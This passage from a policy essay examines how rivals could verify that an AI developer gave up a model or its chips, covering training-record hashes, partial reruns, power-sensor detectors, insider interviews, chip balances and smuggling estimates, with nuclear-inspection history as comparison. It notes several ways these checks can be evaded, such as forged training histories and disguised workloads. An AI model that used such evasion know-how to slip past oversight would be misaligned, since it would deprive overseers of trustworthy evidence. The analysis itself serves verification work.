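5. Inspectors test whether the transcript would really have produced those weights.

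A hash that matches no transcript would reveal an undeclared model. If the hidden run was large, inspectors would need to check only a small number of chips. In the example, an undeclared run on 10,000 of the 200,000 chips would use one chip in twenty. At Shavit's suggested rate of one snapshot every ten days, about 95 per cent of those chips would have saved at least one hash within a month. Inspecting 48 random chips would then give a 90 per cent chance of finding a hash from the hidden run, and inspecting 95 would give a 99 per cent chance.

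Small training runs are much harder to catch than large ones. Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to check about 60 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, but 24,300 chips a year for the same chance of catching one the size of GPT-3. He also estimated that watching ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take some 232 inspectors, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

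Nobody has built this system. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold might lack the necessary security features and be impossible to upgrade. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and some would have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably tell that work from training. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the developer let inspectors monitor.

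Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could protect the logs from a determined state. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break the security module in Intel processors in 2020, and 55 flaws that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing features in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about 120 billion dollars at 30,000 dollars each. A limited version of signed work records exists as open-source software. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used chips' existing security features to run confidential safety tests, but those tests examined a model's behavior, not its training.

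Developers can do part of this without new chips by sending an outside body a hash of each saved version of a model on the day they save it. The hash proves that the file existed by that date, without revealing its contents. The time between two hashes also limits how much computing the developer could have done between those versions. If a rerun shows that the steps from one version to the next should have taken 20,000 chips five days, and the hashes are nine days apart, the developer has to explain the other four days, or 1.9 million chip-hours. Shavit acknowledges that publishing such hashes would not prove that a company had trained no undisclosed models.

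### Rerunning part of the training

A transcript is only the developer's account until someone tests it. Rerunning all of it would cost as much as the original training, so Shavit starts from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who owns a model. The person who trained the model keeps versions of the weights saved at regular intervals. A checker confirms that the first version looks random, picks a few pairs of consecutive versions, repeats the training steps between them, and accepts the record if

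distance between the rerun weights and the saved weights < tolerance

The tolerance is necessary because tiny hardware differences make two runs of the same steps diverge. It also makes forgery easier, and later papers described false training histories that pass the original check. Shavit wrote in 2023 that work on the method still relied on rules of thumb and had no proof of security. Two years later, Baker and colleagues listed tests for spoofed code and data among the open problems.

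A leader's transcript would need a stronger test than an ownership claim does. Someone forging an ownership claim usually has the finished model but not its training history, while a leader has both. A leader might also be willing to use more computing to fake a history than it used for the real training. Shavit suggests two protections. Every run would have to start from random weights generated by a known method from a short seed, so that a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. The developer would also have to deposit a hash of its settings and data before training began, when it could not know which weights the firmware would later record. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the second protection to reinforcement learning, where a model can generate its own training data as it goes.

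Rerunning could also expose secrets, because a transcript contains the developer's most valuable data and methods. Shavit would do the rerun on a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load the real files there, the computers would check them against the earlier hashes, and only the result would leave. Baker and colleagues say the same approach could check work done for users, by rerunning a sample of a model's answers. The developer would have to keep those users' questions and answers until the check, which creates a privacy problem.

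Inspectors can rerun a random sample of the declared work instead of all of it. If they rerun 300 segments and all of them match, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the segments are false. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 matching segments. But in the example, 1 per cent of the chips' time is enough to train 120 models the size of GPT-3.

More recent work tries to make checking practical without exact repetition. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights at each step, and accepts differences up to a limit set by measuring normal variation. The paper notes that exact replay is hard to arrange on the optimised systems that developers use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, would remove the need for trust, but they still require too much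 computation for routine training of large models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that runs the training itself, then signs and hashes a record of the data, settings and result, so the developer cannot quietly rewrite it. The prototype handles only classification and prediction on tables and images.

### Sensors outside the chip

Inspectors can use their own sensor, which does not depend on the developer's chips or software. In the most direct test so far, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on the declared work (processing users' prompts, generating answers and idling) so that it would flag anything else. He then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the answers. The detector caught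 them all, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Kimpson's result depends on the quality of the recordings used to set up the detector. When he left out one kind of declared work, the detector raised almost constant alarms, which inspectors would at least notice. When he mixed training into the recordings, it could miss hidden training, so inspectors would have to witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. The model had 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip, while leading models are trained on many thousands. The simulated cheat also did not adapt to the detector. Two earlier studies that he describes trained detectors on examples of forbidden work. These detectors identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but the accuracy of one fell to 43 per cent against a disguise it had not seen.

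An alarm also shows only that the chip was doing undeclared work. Kimpson's detector reacted the same way to scientific computing and to training whose results he threw away. This is enough for the chip-hour account, because any undeclared work needs an explanation.

Measuring the power used over a long period is less informative, because a calculation's energy use varies with the numbers and the precision it uses. Kimpson and colleagues found on Nvidia A100 chips that inspectors relying on a power meter and a declaration could miss hidden work equal to at least 41 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. In the worst case the figure was 116 per cent. It can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. They could reduce the hidden work to about 6 per cent only by assuming, among other things, that inspectors could observe the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method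 yet does. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, proposes a way to recognise training from the pattern of a whole building's power use, but tests it on simulated data.

Sensors also record only from the day someone installs them. For earlier years, inspectors might have electricity bills, as they did in South Africa. Bills could support a claim that a data centre had stood idle, since working chips draw far more power than idle ones, but they would give little indication of which model a busy data centre was training. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company's invoices would be better evidence because another firm had kept them. Foreign suppliers' records similarly helped expose Iraq's biological programme. But a rival that suspects the leader's government would want to know whether that government could influence the cloud company.

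### What insiders can add

When records are inadequate, one well-placed person can bring new evidence to light, as Hussein Kamel, Iraq's weapons minister, did by defecting to Jordan. The government of Saddam Hussein, his father-in-law, could not know what he would reveal. Within weeks it handed over an archive from a farm he owned and blamed him for hiding it. Much of the new evidence therefore came from officials who expected him to contradict them, before his own account could be tested.

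Kamel also told UN and IAEA inspectors in Amman that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons and that none remained. The Iraq Survey Group's findings nine years later largely confirmed this. Yet in 2002 American officials cited his defection as a reason to distrust inspections, and the public learned of his statement that the weapons were gone only in early 2003. The regime's supporters had killed him within days of his return to Iraq in February 1996.

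Kamel's statements warranted caution because he had helped to deceive the inspectors for years and hoped to replace Saddam. His claims that things were hidden were also easier to check than his claims that nothing was left, because an insider can tell inspectors where to search for something hidden but can vouch for its absence only as far as he would have known. Similarly, an AI engineer who reported an undeclared model could name the chips and dates for inspectors to compare with logs, but an engineer's statement that no such model existed would be credible only about the projects that engineer could see.

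Insiders are a better source of evidence about an undeclared training run than about a copied file, because a large run needs many people to prepare data, write code, repair failed machines and approve the cost. Suppose ten of a developer's 300 engineers know about a hidden run, and each would give something away in an interview 30 per cent of the time. If inspectors interview 30 engineers chosen at random, their chance of learning about the run is about 26 per cent. If they can work out which ten to question, it is 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the engineers as independent, so inspectors would do worse against people who had rehearsed a story together. But the example shows why staff lists and access logs matter, since inspectors can use them to work out whom to interview.

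Interviews can also help fill gaps in records, as they did in South Africa. If 20,000 of an AI developer's chips had stood idle for a week, inspectors could ask several employees separately why, then compare their answers with repair orders and messages from the time. A consistent explanation would make the gap weaker evidence of a hidden model.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods of verification, including whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical and use chip security features, taps on network cables and physical sensors. They expect all three technical methods to be open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. The personnel methods need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Staff would also need protection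 from the leader's own government. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential reporting channels, and cite a case in which an AI company suppressed whistleblowers.

### What to start recording now

Scher and Thiergart argue that access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. That works for the present, but an inspector who arrives in 2029 cannot visit a data centre as it was in 2026. A leader that might one day want others to believe its account would have to start keeping at least these records:

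- **Chips:** the serial number, location and dates of service of each one, with the supplier's invoices.
- **Jobs:** which work ran on which chips and when, including failed experiments, answers to users and idle time.
- **Training runs:** the code, settings, starting seed and order of the data, with a hash deposited outside the company before each run begins.
- **Saved weights:** enough intermediate versions to rerun parts of the training, with a hash of each deposited on the day.
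- **People:** who worked on each run, who approved it and who could reach the files.
- **Equipment:** some chips of each type and the software that ran on them, so that reruns remain possible after the developer has replaced the rest.

Most developers probably keep some of these records for their own use, as South Africa's plant operators did. The outside deposit matters most, because a developer could later rewrite a job log that sits only on its own servers. If it sends a hash of the log to an outside party each night, it can still falsify that day's entry, but it has to do so before it knows what inspectors will ask. The false entry would also have to match the saved weights, repair orders, invoices and staff's memories.

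Keeping all this would be expensive. A one-terabyte model saved every hour for 100 days fills 2,400 terabytes, and a developer may have many runs going at once. Shavit thinks companies would accept a 1 per cent increase in training costs much more readily than a 20 per cent increase.

Keeping the training records also conflicts with giving up the capability. A training transcript contains the data, the method and saved versions of the model, so anyone with it can resume training from a nearly finished version. Inspectors in South Africa faced the same problem with the bomb records, and burned them. An AI leader could let inspectors rerun samples of its training in a sealed facility while the weights still exist, then delete the transcripts along with the model. It could keep the hashes and job logs, since nobody can rebuild a model from them. If the leader deleted the weights and transcripts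 before the inspection, the hashes would still show that certain files had existed, but nobody could test what had been in them.

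## Counting and removing AI chips, and whether chips or weights should be given up

The chip-hour account depends on an accurate count of the leader's chips. The leader could also give up chips instead of its model, or along with it, and other governments could watch the chips being removed.

### Why chips resemble uranium

Like highly enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are very hard to make, and few organisations make them. Chips designed by five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the American research institute Epoch AI.

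Working chips also use so much electricity that large numbers of them are hard to overlook. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the world's AI power use, tens of gigawatts, with that of New York State. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, enough to run the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at about 1.1 kilowatts each. Chips also need a building with cooling equipment and a grid connection, and they cannot be copied over a network.

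In some ways chips are easier to account for than uranium. Measurements of uranium always have some error, but chips are separate items with serial numbers, so a complete list of them could in principle have none. Inspectors would also have less history to reconstruct than the nuclear inspectors in South Africa, who needed fifteen years of records. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate chips more than two years old provide only about a ninth of the total.

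Chips are harder to count in other ways. A chip in a box gives off neither radiation nor heat. The total also grows so fast that the same small percentage error soon covers many more chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power that makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

### The chip balance

The account for a country resembles the uranium balance in South Africa:

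missing chips = made or bought − exported − scrapped − declared

Because some chips are much faster than others, Epoch AI converts them all into H100 equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Inspectors would count the chips of each model and convert the totals only at the end.

The United States has the most AI chips, so it makes a useful example. Epoch AI's customs research suggests that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 per cent in China. Applying that share to the world total at the end of 2025 gives a rough balance:

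| Entry | Million H100 equivalents | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20 | Makers do not publish exact sales |
| Went to other countries | −5.6 | Customs records miss some smuggling |
| Scrapped | Unknown | Epoch AI does not track it, but thinks it is small |
| Declared | None | No country has made a declaration |
| Left to explain | Up to 14.4 | |

Without a declaration nobody can calculate how many chips are missing, but the other entries indicate how large an error the balance could contain. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for single types of chip could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. An error that size on the American total would put it anywhere between 9.6 and 21.6 million H100 equivalents. The real margin should be narrower, because errors on different chips partly cancel out and Nvidia has disclosed more about its sales than the other makers. But even a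 5 per cent error would be 720,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an error of about that proportion, corrected in April 2026. Its data on who owns Nvidia chips had counted some of Oracle's twice, which inflated the world total by around 1 million.

Many chips that makers have sold are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, because data centres take months to install them. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, so a census that covered only working data centres would have missed up to two-fifths of the stock.

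Smuggling gives an idea of how many chips can escape even a government that is trying to trace them. The United States bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100 equivalents there by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI added up allegations in indictments and press reports about chips that had left legal supply chains, and separately estimated how many chips sellers in China were trading. The reported cases come to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI had to guess what share of the smuggling is reported, and allowed for anything between 10 and 80 per cent.

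ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

If a similar share of the American stock escaped the count, 200,000 to 1.2 million H100 equivalents would be missing. The low end of that range would match the world's largest AI data centre in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. This is only a rough guide, because a leader hiding chips at home would not need to get them past customs but would have to keep its own staff quiet.

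Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In uranium accounting this gap would be called a shipper/receiver difference, and at 37 per cent it is very large. Chips in storage or in transit could explain part of it, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. Agencies in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia were still investigating in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

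Nuclear inspectors have a set amount of material that they must not miss, enough for one bomb. Nobody has set such an amount for chips, and the candidates differ enormously. Scher and Thiergart think that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could do a large training run together, and that a group of 128 could run a model. Out of 14.4 million chips, 5,000 is 0.035 per cent and 128 is less than 0.001 per cent. No estimate from sales figures will be that accurate, so inspectors would need lists of individual chips to rule out a remainder of either size.

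### Ways to check the count

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten checks into those that work without the inspected country's consent, those that need access to its sites, and those that need special hardware in the chips. A leader that wanted others to believe it had given up a capability would presumably consent to the checks that need site access.

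**Sales records.** Chip makers' shipping lists would replace outside estimates with a count, and inspectors could compare them with buyers' lists. This works less well when a company uses its own chips. Google was the only direct customer for its chips until 2026, so Epoch AI estimates their number from data on Google's supplier, Broadcom. It is least confident about the chips that Amazon designs for itself. A foreign rival might also distrust an American maker's books. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip factories. Many of these are in Taiwan, so inspectors would have a second set of records outside the leader's territory. A Chinese leader would be harder to check in this way because more of its chips would come from factories at home, though for now those chips are few. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power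 as Nvidia in 2026.

Customs records should show the same shipment as an export from one country and an import to the other. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded 0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Such gaps can also arise because countries classify goods or attribute their origin differently.

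Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence but finds far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about 13.4 million dollars. It also identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

**Satellite and power data.** Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of a working data centre. Outsiders could also estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use, though Wasil and colleagues expect this to reveal only large violations. 200,000 H100s, at 1.1 kilowatts each, would draw 220 megawatts. A site with 5,000 would draw less than 6 megawatts, about as much as 4,400 American homes, and would be much harder to notice.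 Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

International inspectors could start visiting data centres almost at once, because counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology. The cameras would show whether any declared chip left the building. MIRI compares these visits to the inspections under the START treaties, in which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces.

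A visit by itself shows only what was there that day. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, American prosecutors allege that three people connected with the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of equipment and deceived auditors who came to check on it. No court has tested the allegations yet, but they are a good reason to verify each chip's identity instead of counting boxes.

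**Location checks.** A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own secret key. As in the timed tests of memory erasure, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be less than about 500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow its location to a region without disclosing the exact building. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the key the main weakness, because whoever held it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They think chips would need better protection against tampering for such checks to withstand a determined state.

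Chip makers and legislators disagree about how practical it is to track chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the tracking bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

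CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is at most about 1 per cent of the world's stock. Nvidia said in late 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software and would visit customers after delivery.

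### What the law requires in 2026

An American rule that took effect in November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify who is using the chips. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule covers remote use, which a count of chips cannot reveal.

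The Chip Security Act would go further, though it was not yet law in early December 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits have to be random or at very short notice, because a regular timetable lets the owner prepare. Rehman does not claim legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

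Both measures aim to keep American chips from rivals, so they cover chips outside the United States. They would not help a rival count the 72 per cent of AI computing power inside the country. An American leader that wanted others to count its chips would have to offer access that no law requires.

### Gathering, removing and destroying chips

Scher and Thiergart also suggest concentrating AI chips in fewer places, so that fewer governments have to co-operate. Ownership is already concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A treaty could start with those five companies, but the remaining 29 per cent is about 5.8 million H100 equivalents, almost nine times Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers took to China.

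Once the chips are in known places, inspectors could watch workers remove or shred them and check each serial number against the list. They would also need to record the serial numbers of broken chips. Otherwise a leader could explain any shortage by saying the missing chips had failed, and scrap would become the weak point in the accounting, as waste was in South Africa's nuclear accounting.

Removing the chips would be expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site. Chips in custody would earn nothing and lose value each year as faster ones came out, whereas Kazakhstan's uranium would have been just as dangerous decades later.

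Removing chips would also have only a temporary effect unless inspectors controlled new supplies. If the world's stock tripled to 20 million H100 equivalents in 2025, chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. If they sold 2.5 times as many in 2026, they would replace the entire 2025 stock in about seven months. Any agreement to give up chips would therefore have to cover the leader's purchases and the factories that supply it.

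An agreement to give up chips would have to cover rented chips too. OpenAI and Anthropic run most of their work on chips that belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. If either company announced that it had given up its chips, it would mainly be ending contracts, which it could sign again. The owners would still have the chips and could rent them to someone else. A company can give up compute convincingly only if the cloud companies, or the government that regulates them, promise not to supply it.

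### The case for each

A leader could give up chips, weights or both. One argument for giving up chips is that inspectors can count them and watch their destruction, whereas it is hard to prove that anyone has deleted a file. Harack and colleagues point out that developers can train and run AI only on computing hardware, so controls on it should stay relevant even if methods change. A leader that deleted its weights but kept its chips could also train a replacement model.

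The argument for giving up weights is that they are the capability, while chips are general-purpose machines. A leader that shipped a million chips abroad but kept the weights would need only a few servers to run them, too few for any chip count to detect. Most chips also do work unrelated to the decisive model. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is probably used to recommend videos, generate images or run smaller developers' models, and some supports work in biology and robotics.

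The disagreement is largely about how many copies of the model a leader would have to run to gain a decisive advantage. If a few copies could find the weakness that disables an opponent's defences, 128 chips might be enough, and removing the other million would not make the rival safe. If the advantage comes from doing the work of a million engineers, a hidden copy on 128 chips poses little threat, and removing chips works well. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more computing power while they run, without a new training run. This strengthens the case for limiting chips, because a leader with few of them could not use its model's full abilities.

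Giving up both would protect the rival better than giving up either, though by less than multiplying the two risks suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival sees a 20 per cent chance that the leader kept a copy of its weights, and a 10 per cent chance that it kept enough chips to run the model on a large scale. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 2 per cent. But a leader that cheats on one is more likely to cheat on the other. If half of the leaders that kept a copy also kept the chips, the chance of both would be 10 per cent. The chance that the leader could still run the model on a small scale would stay close to 20 per cent however many chips it destroyed, because almost anyone could keep or buy 128 chips.

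Scher and Thiergart describe a way to preserve some civilian use of the chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the far larger quantities of data that chips must exchange to train a large model together. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the developer's code. A leader that had deleted its model could then keep running other developers' models but could not train a replacement on those chips. If it had kept a copy, it could run that too, unless inspectors also checked which models the chips were running.

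### Three proposals and what they concede

The three most comprehensive studies of AI verification concentrate on how states use chips. Harack and colleagues examine five types of agreement: sharing knowledge, sharing resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI. None is an agreement to give up a capability. The closest is the transfer of chips, which they consider verifiable today if the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them.

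They find that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One of these assumptions is that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They concede that spying and satellites cannot reliably reveal what another state's chips are computing, and that detailed rules for AI weapons would be very hard to verify even with years of preparation.

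Scher and Thiergart, in a study for MIRI, describe ways to locate chips, confirm that known chips are not doing large-scale training, and check that tests of a model are genuine. Besides physical inspection, they favour a secure processor beside each chip that would monitor it and could block forbidden connections. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They acknowledge that the whole scheme depends on substantial political will, that distributed training may require inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres, and that methods of recognising forbidden work are hard to protect against a state trying to defeat them.

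Baker and colleagues would have inspectors account for the use of known chips and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. To keep inspectors out of ordinary research and business, the scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. This limit makes the scheme more acceptable and suits rules on training, but a leader that had kept its weights could run them on 128 chips and stay outside the scheme. Baker and colleagues concede that even a perfectly verified rule can fail to reduce the danger if it limits the wrong thing.

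### Five tests

The table compares chips and weights as things to give up.

| Test | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by serial number, if the makers open their records | Only the copies they know about |
| Can the leader copy it? | No, but it can buy or rent more | Yes, perfectly |
| Can inspectors find a remainder? | Probably, if it is hundreds of thousands of working chips; hardly, if it is a few hundred | Only through insiders or luck, unless monitors confined the model from the start |
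| What does a remainder allow? | A few hundred can run a model the leader still has; a million can train new ones | Everything the model can do, on whatever chips the leader can get |
| What civilian use is lost? | Most AI services that relied on those chips | The services of one model |

The remainder test has the widest range of outcomes. A developer with the computing power of a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That much computing power could go missing from the American balance. How quickly the leader could rebuild a leading model with a smaller remainder depends on its methods as well as its chips.

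Chips are easier to count than weights and harder to copy, so a rival that needs evidence would prefer that the leader give up chips. The leader and its customers care most about civilian use, which giving up weights would disrupt less. OpenAI serves around a billion people, who could move to another company's model if OpenAI deleted its own, but not if the chips that run all such models were gone. A leader is therefore likely to offer its weights first, although that is the offer a rival is least able to check.

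A rival could reasonably accept the leader giving up its weights instead of its chips if the leader also let inspectors count the chips and restrict their connections, and if chipmakers and cloud companies opened their records. These measures would make a large secret training run much harder while leaving most chips in use. But if the rival fears what a single hidden copy of the weights could do on a few servers, it would gain little from the chip count and would have to rely on insiders or on confinement that began before training.

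## Secret know-how: why it cannot be handed in and what publishing it proves

A leader that gave up its chips and weights would still have the people who trained the model. Unlike an owner who hands over uranium, they would still have their know-how after sharing it with others.

The United States had this problem with Britain, its closest ally. More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and all but one handed in every document when they went home. Britain still knew the principles of the design. When it began its own bomb project in 1947, members of the team helped compile "a working manual" for the American bomb from memory. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had taken papers away and had already given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb.

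### Skill that can fade

Britain needed five years to build and test an atomic bomb, even though it had a manual for one. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses such cases to argue that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as documents. People pass on this practical skill by working together, so it can die out. The paper argues that if every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, a later team would have to reinvent the bomb even if it had the old drawings.

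Their full argument, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with how badly the physicists underestimated the work at Los Alamos. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plans provided for 43 people. By 1945 the technical staff was about 3,000. The nuclear physics was largely in place when the laboratory opened, and much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting off detonators at almost the same instant. The two sociologists concede that some of the missing knowledge may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

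They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on nuclear weapons design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Others said that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to emphasise skills that only testing could maintain. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that these skills mattered.

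The history of later bomb programmes provides a rougher test:

| Programme | Design knowledge at the start | Years to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–45 | Published physics and wartime research | 3 |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Fuchs's description and diagram | 4 |
| Britain, 1947–52 | Staff from Los Alamos and their manual | 5 |
| France, 1955–60 | No known foreign design | 5 |
| China, 1955–64 | No known foreign design (some shredded Soviet papers later, in 1960) | 9 |

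The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain changed the design twice, and its engineers used adhesive tape to fill gaps around explosive charges that had shrunk unevenly in their moulds. But all five countries also had to produce uranium or plutonium, so the total times do not show how long the design work alone would have taken. France had no foreign design and was as quick as Britain, which could mean that documents help little or that money and material mattered more.

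An experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, counts against the argument. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded on paper. But they had some help from people with the experience they lacked, because they could describe any test in writing and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result. They also never had to cast an explosive or machine a core.

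MacKenzie and Spinardi accept three limits on their claim. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which would encourage a new team to persist. Work on nuclear power and conventional explosives would keep some of the skills alive. A group content with a crude weapon might need less skill than any national programme has used. Similar limits apply to AI, and the first is probably the most important, because a rival that has seen what a model can do knows that such a model can be built.

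### Engineers who went on working

A skill fades only if the people who have it stop using it. South Africa burned its bomb records, but the engineers from its nuclear programme could take other work.

On 1 September 2004 police raided Tradefin, an engineering company outside Johannesburg, and found 11 freight containers ready for shipment. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that the containers held a two-storey system of pipes, pumps and valves for a 1,000-centrifuge enrichment plant in Libya. The customer was Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, had worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s. Police charged him with trafficking in nuclear technology, but prosecutors dropped the charges in return for his evidence.

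Meyer implicated his associates Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, the managing director and design director of another company, Krisch Engineering. According to a government affidavit, their company had imported equipment for the old nuclear programme in breach of sanctions. Both men said they had thought the system was for purifying water. In September 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty to seven counts, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *S v Gerhard Wisser* (2007). He admitted helping to make systems for the Libyan plant between 1999 and 2003. Swissinfo's *Nuclear smuggler given suspended sentence* (2008) reported that Geiges also admitted guilt and received a 13-year suspended sentence.

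Wisser's plea also covered three autoclaves (heated pressure vessels) made for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in 1994 and 1995. The trade began within about two years of the IAEA's September 1993 report on South Africa. The agency was still checking on the old programme's machine tools, but these checks did not restrict what the engineers could do.

The case gives MacKenzie and Spinardi some support. The Pakistani drawings were so poor that Meyer complained and Geiges had to refine them, so experienced engineers supplied what the drawings lacked. Their experience was still useful about ten years after South Africa had stopped making bombs. But it was not enough for the centrifuge rotors, which the group also planned to make but gave up on because it could not get the special steel in South Africa.

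How much the three men learned from the old programme is unclear. Wisser and Geiges were immigrants who ran a private company, and much of the work was pipe-fitting that a good engineer could learn elsewhere. A full trial might have settled this, but Geiges's plea ended the trial, which could have lasted up to three years, and spared the government from airing its nuclear secrets, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008).

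Skilled people can be counted, unlike copies of a file. One of the sociologists' interviewees estimated that there were about fifty good American weapon designers in the late 1980s. A leader could name its experts, find them other work and let inspectors keep in touch with them. This would make a large secret project harder to staff, but it could not prevent a few former employees from selling what they knew.

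### What publication ends

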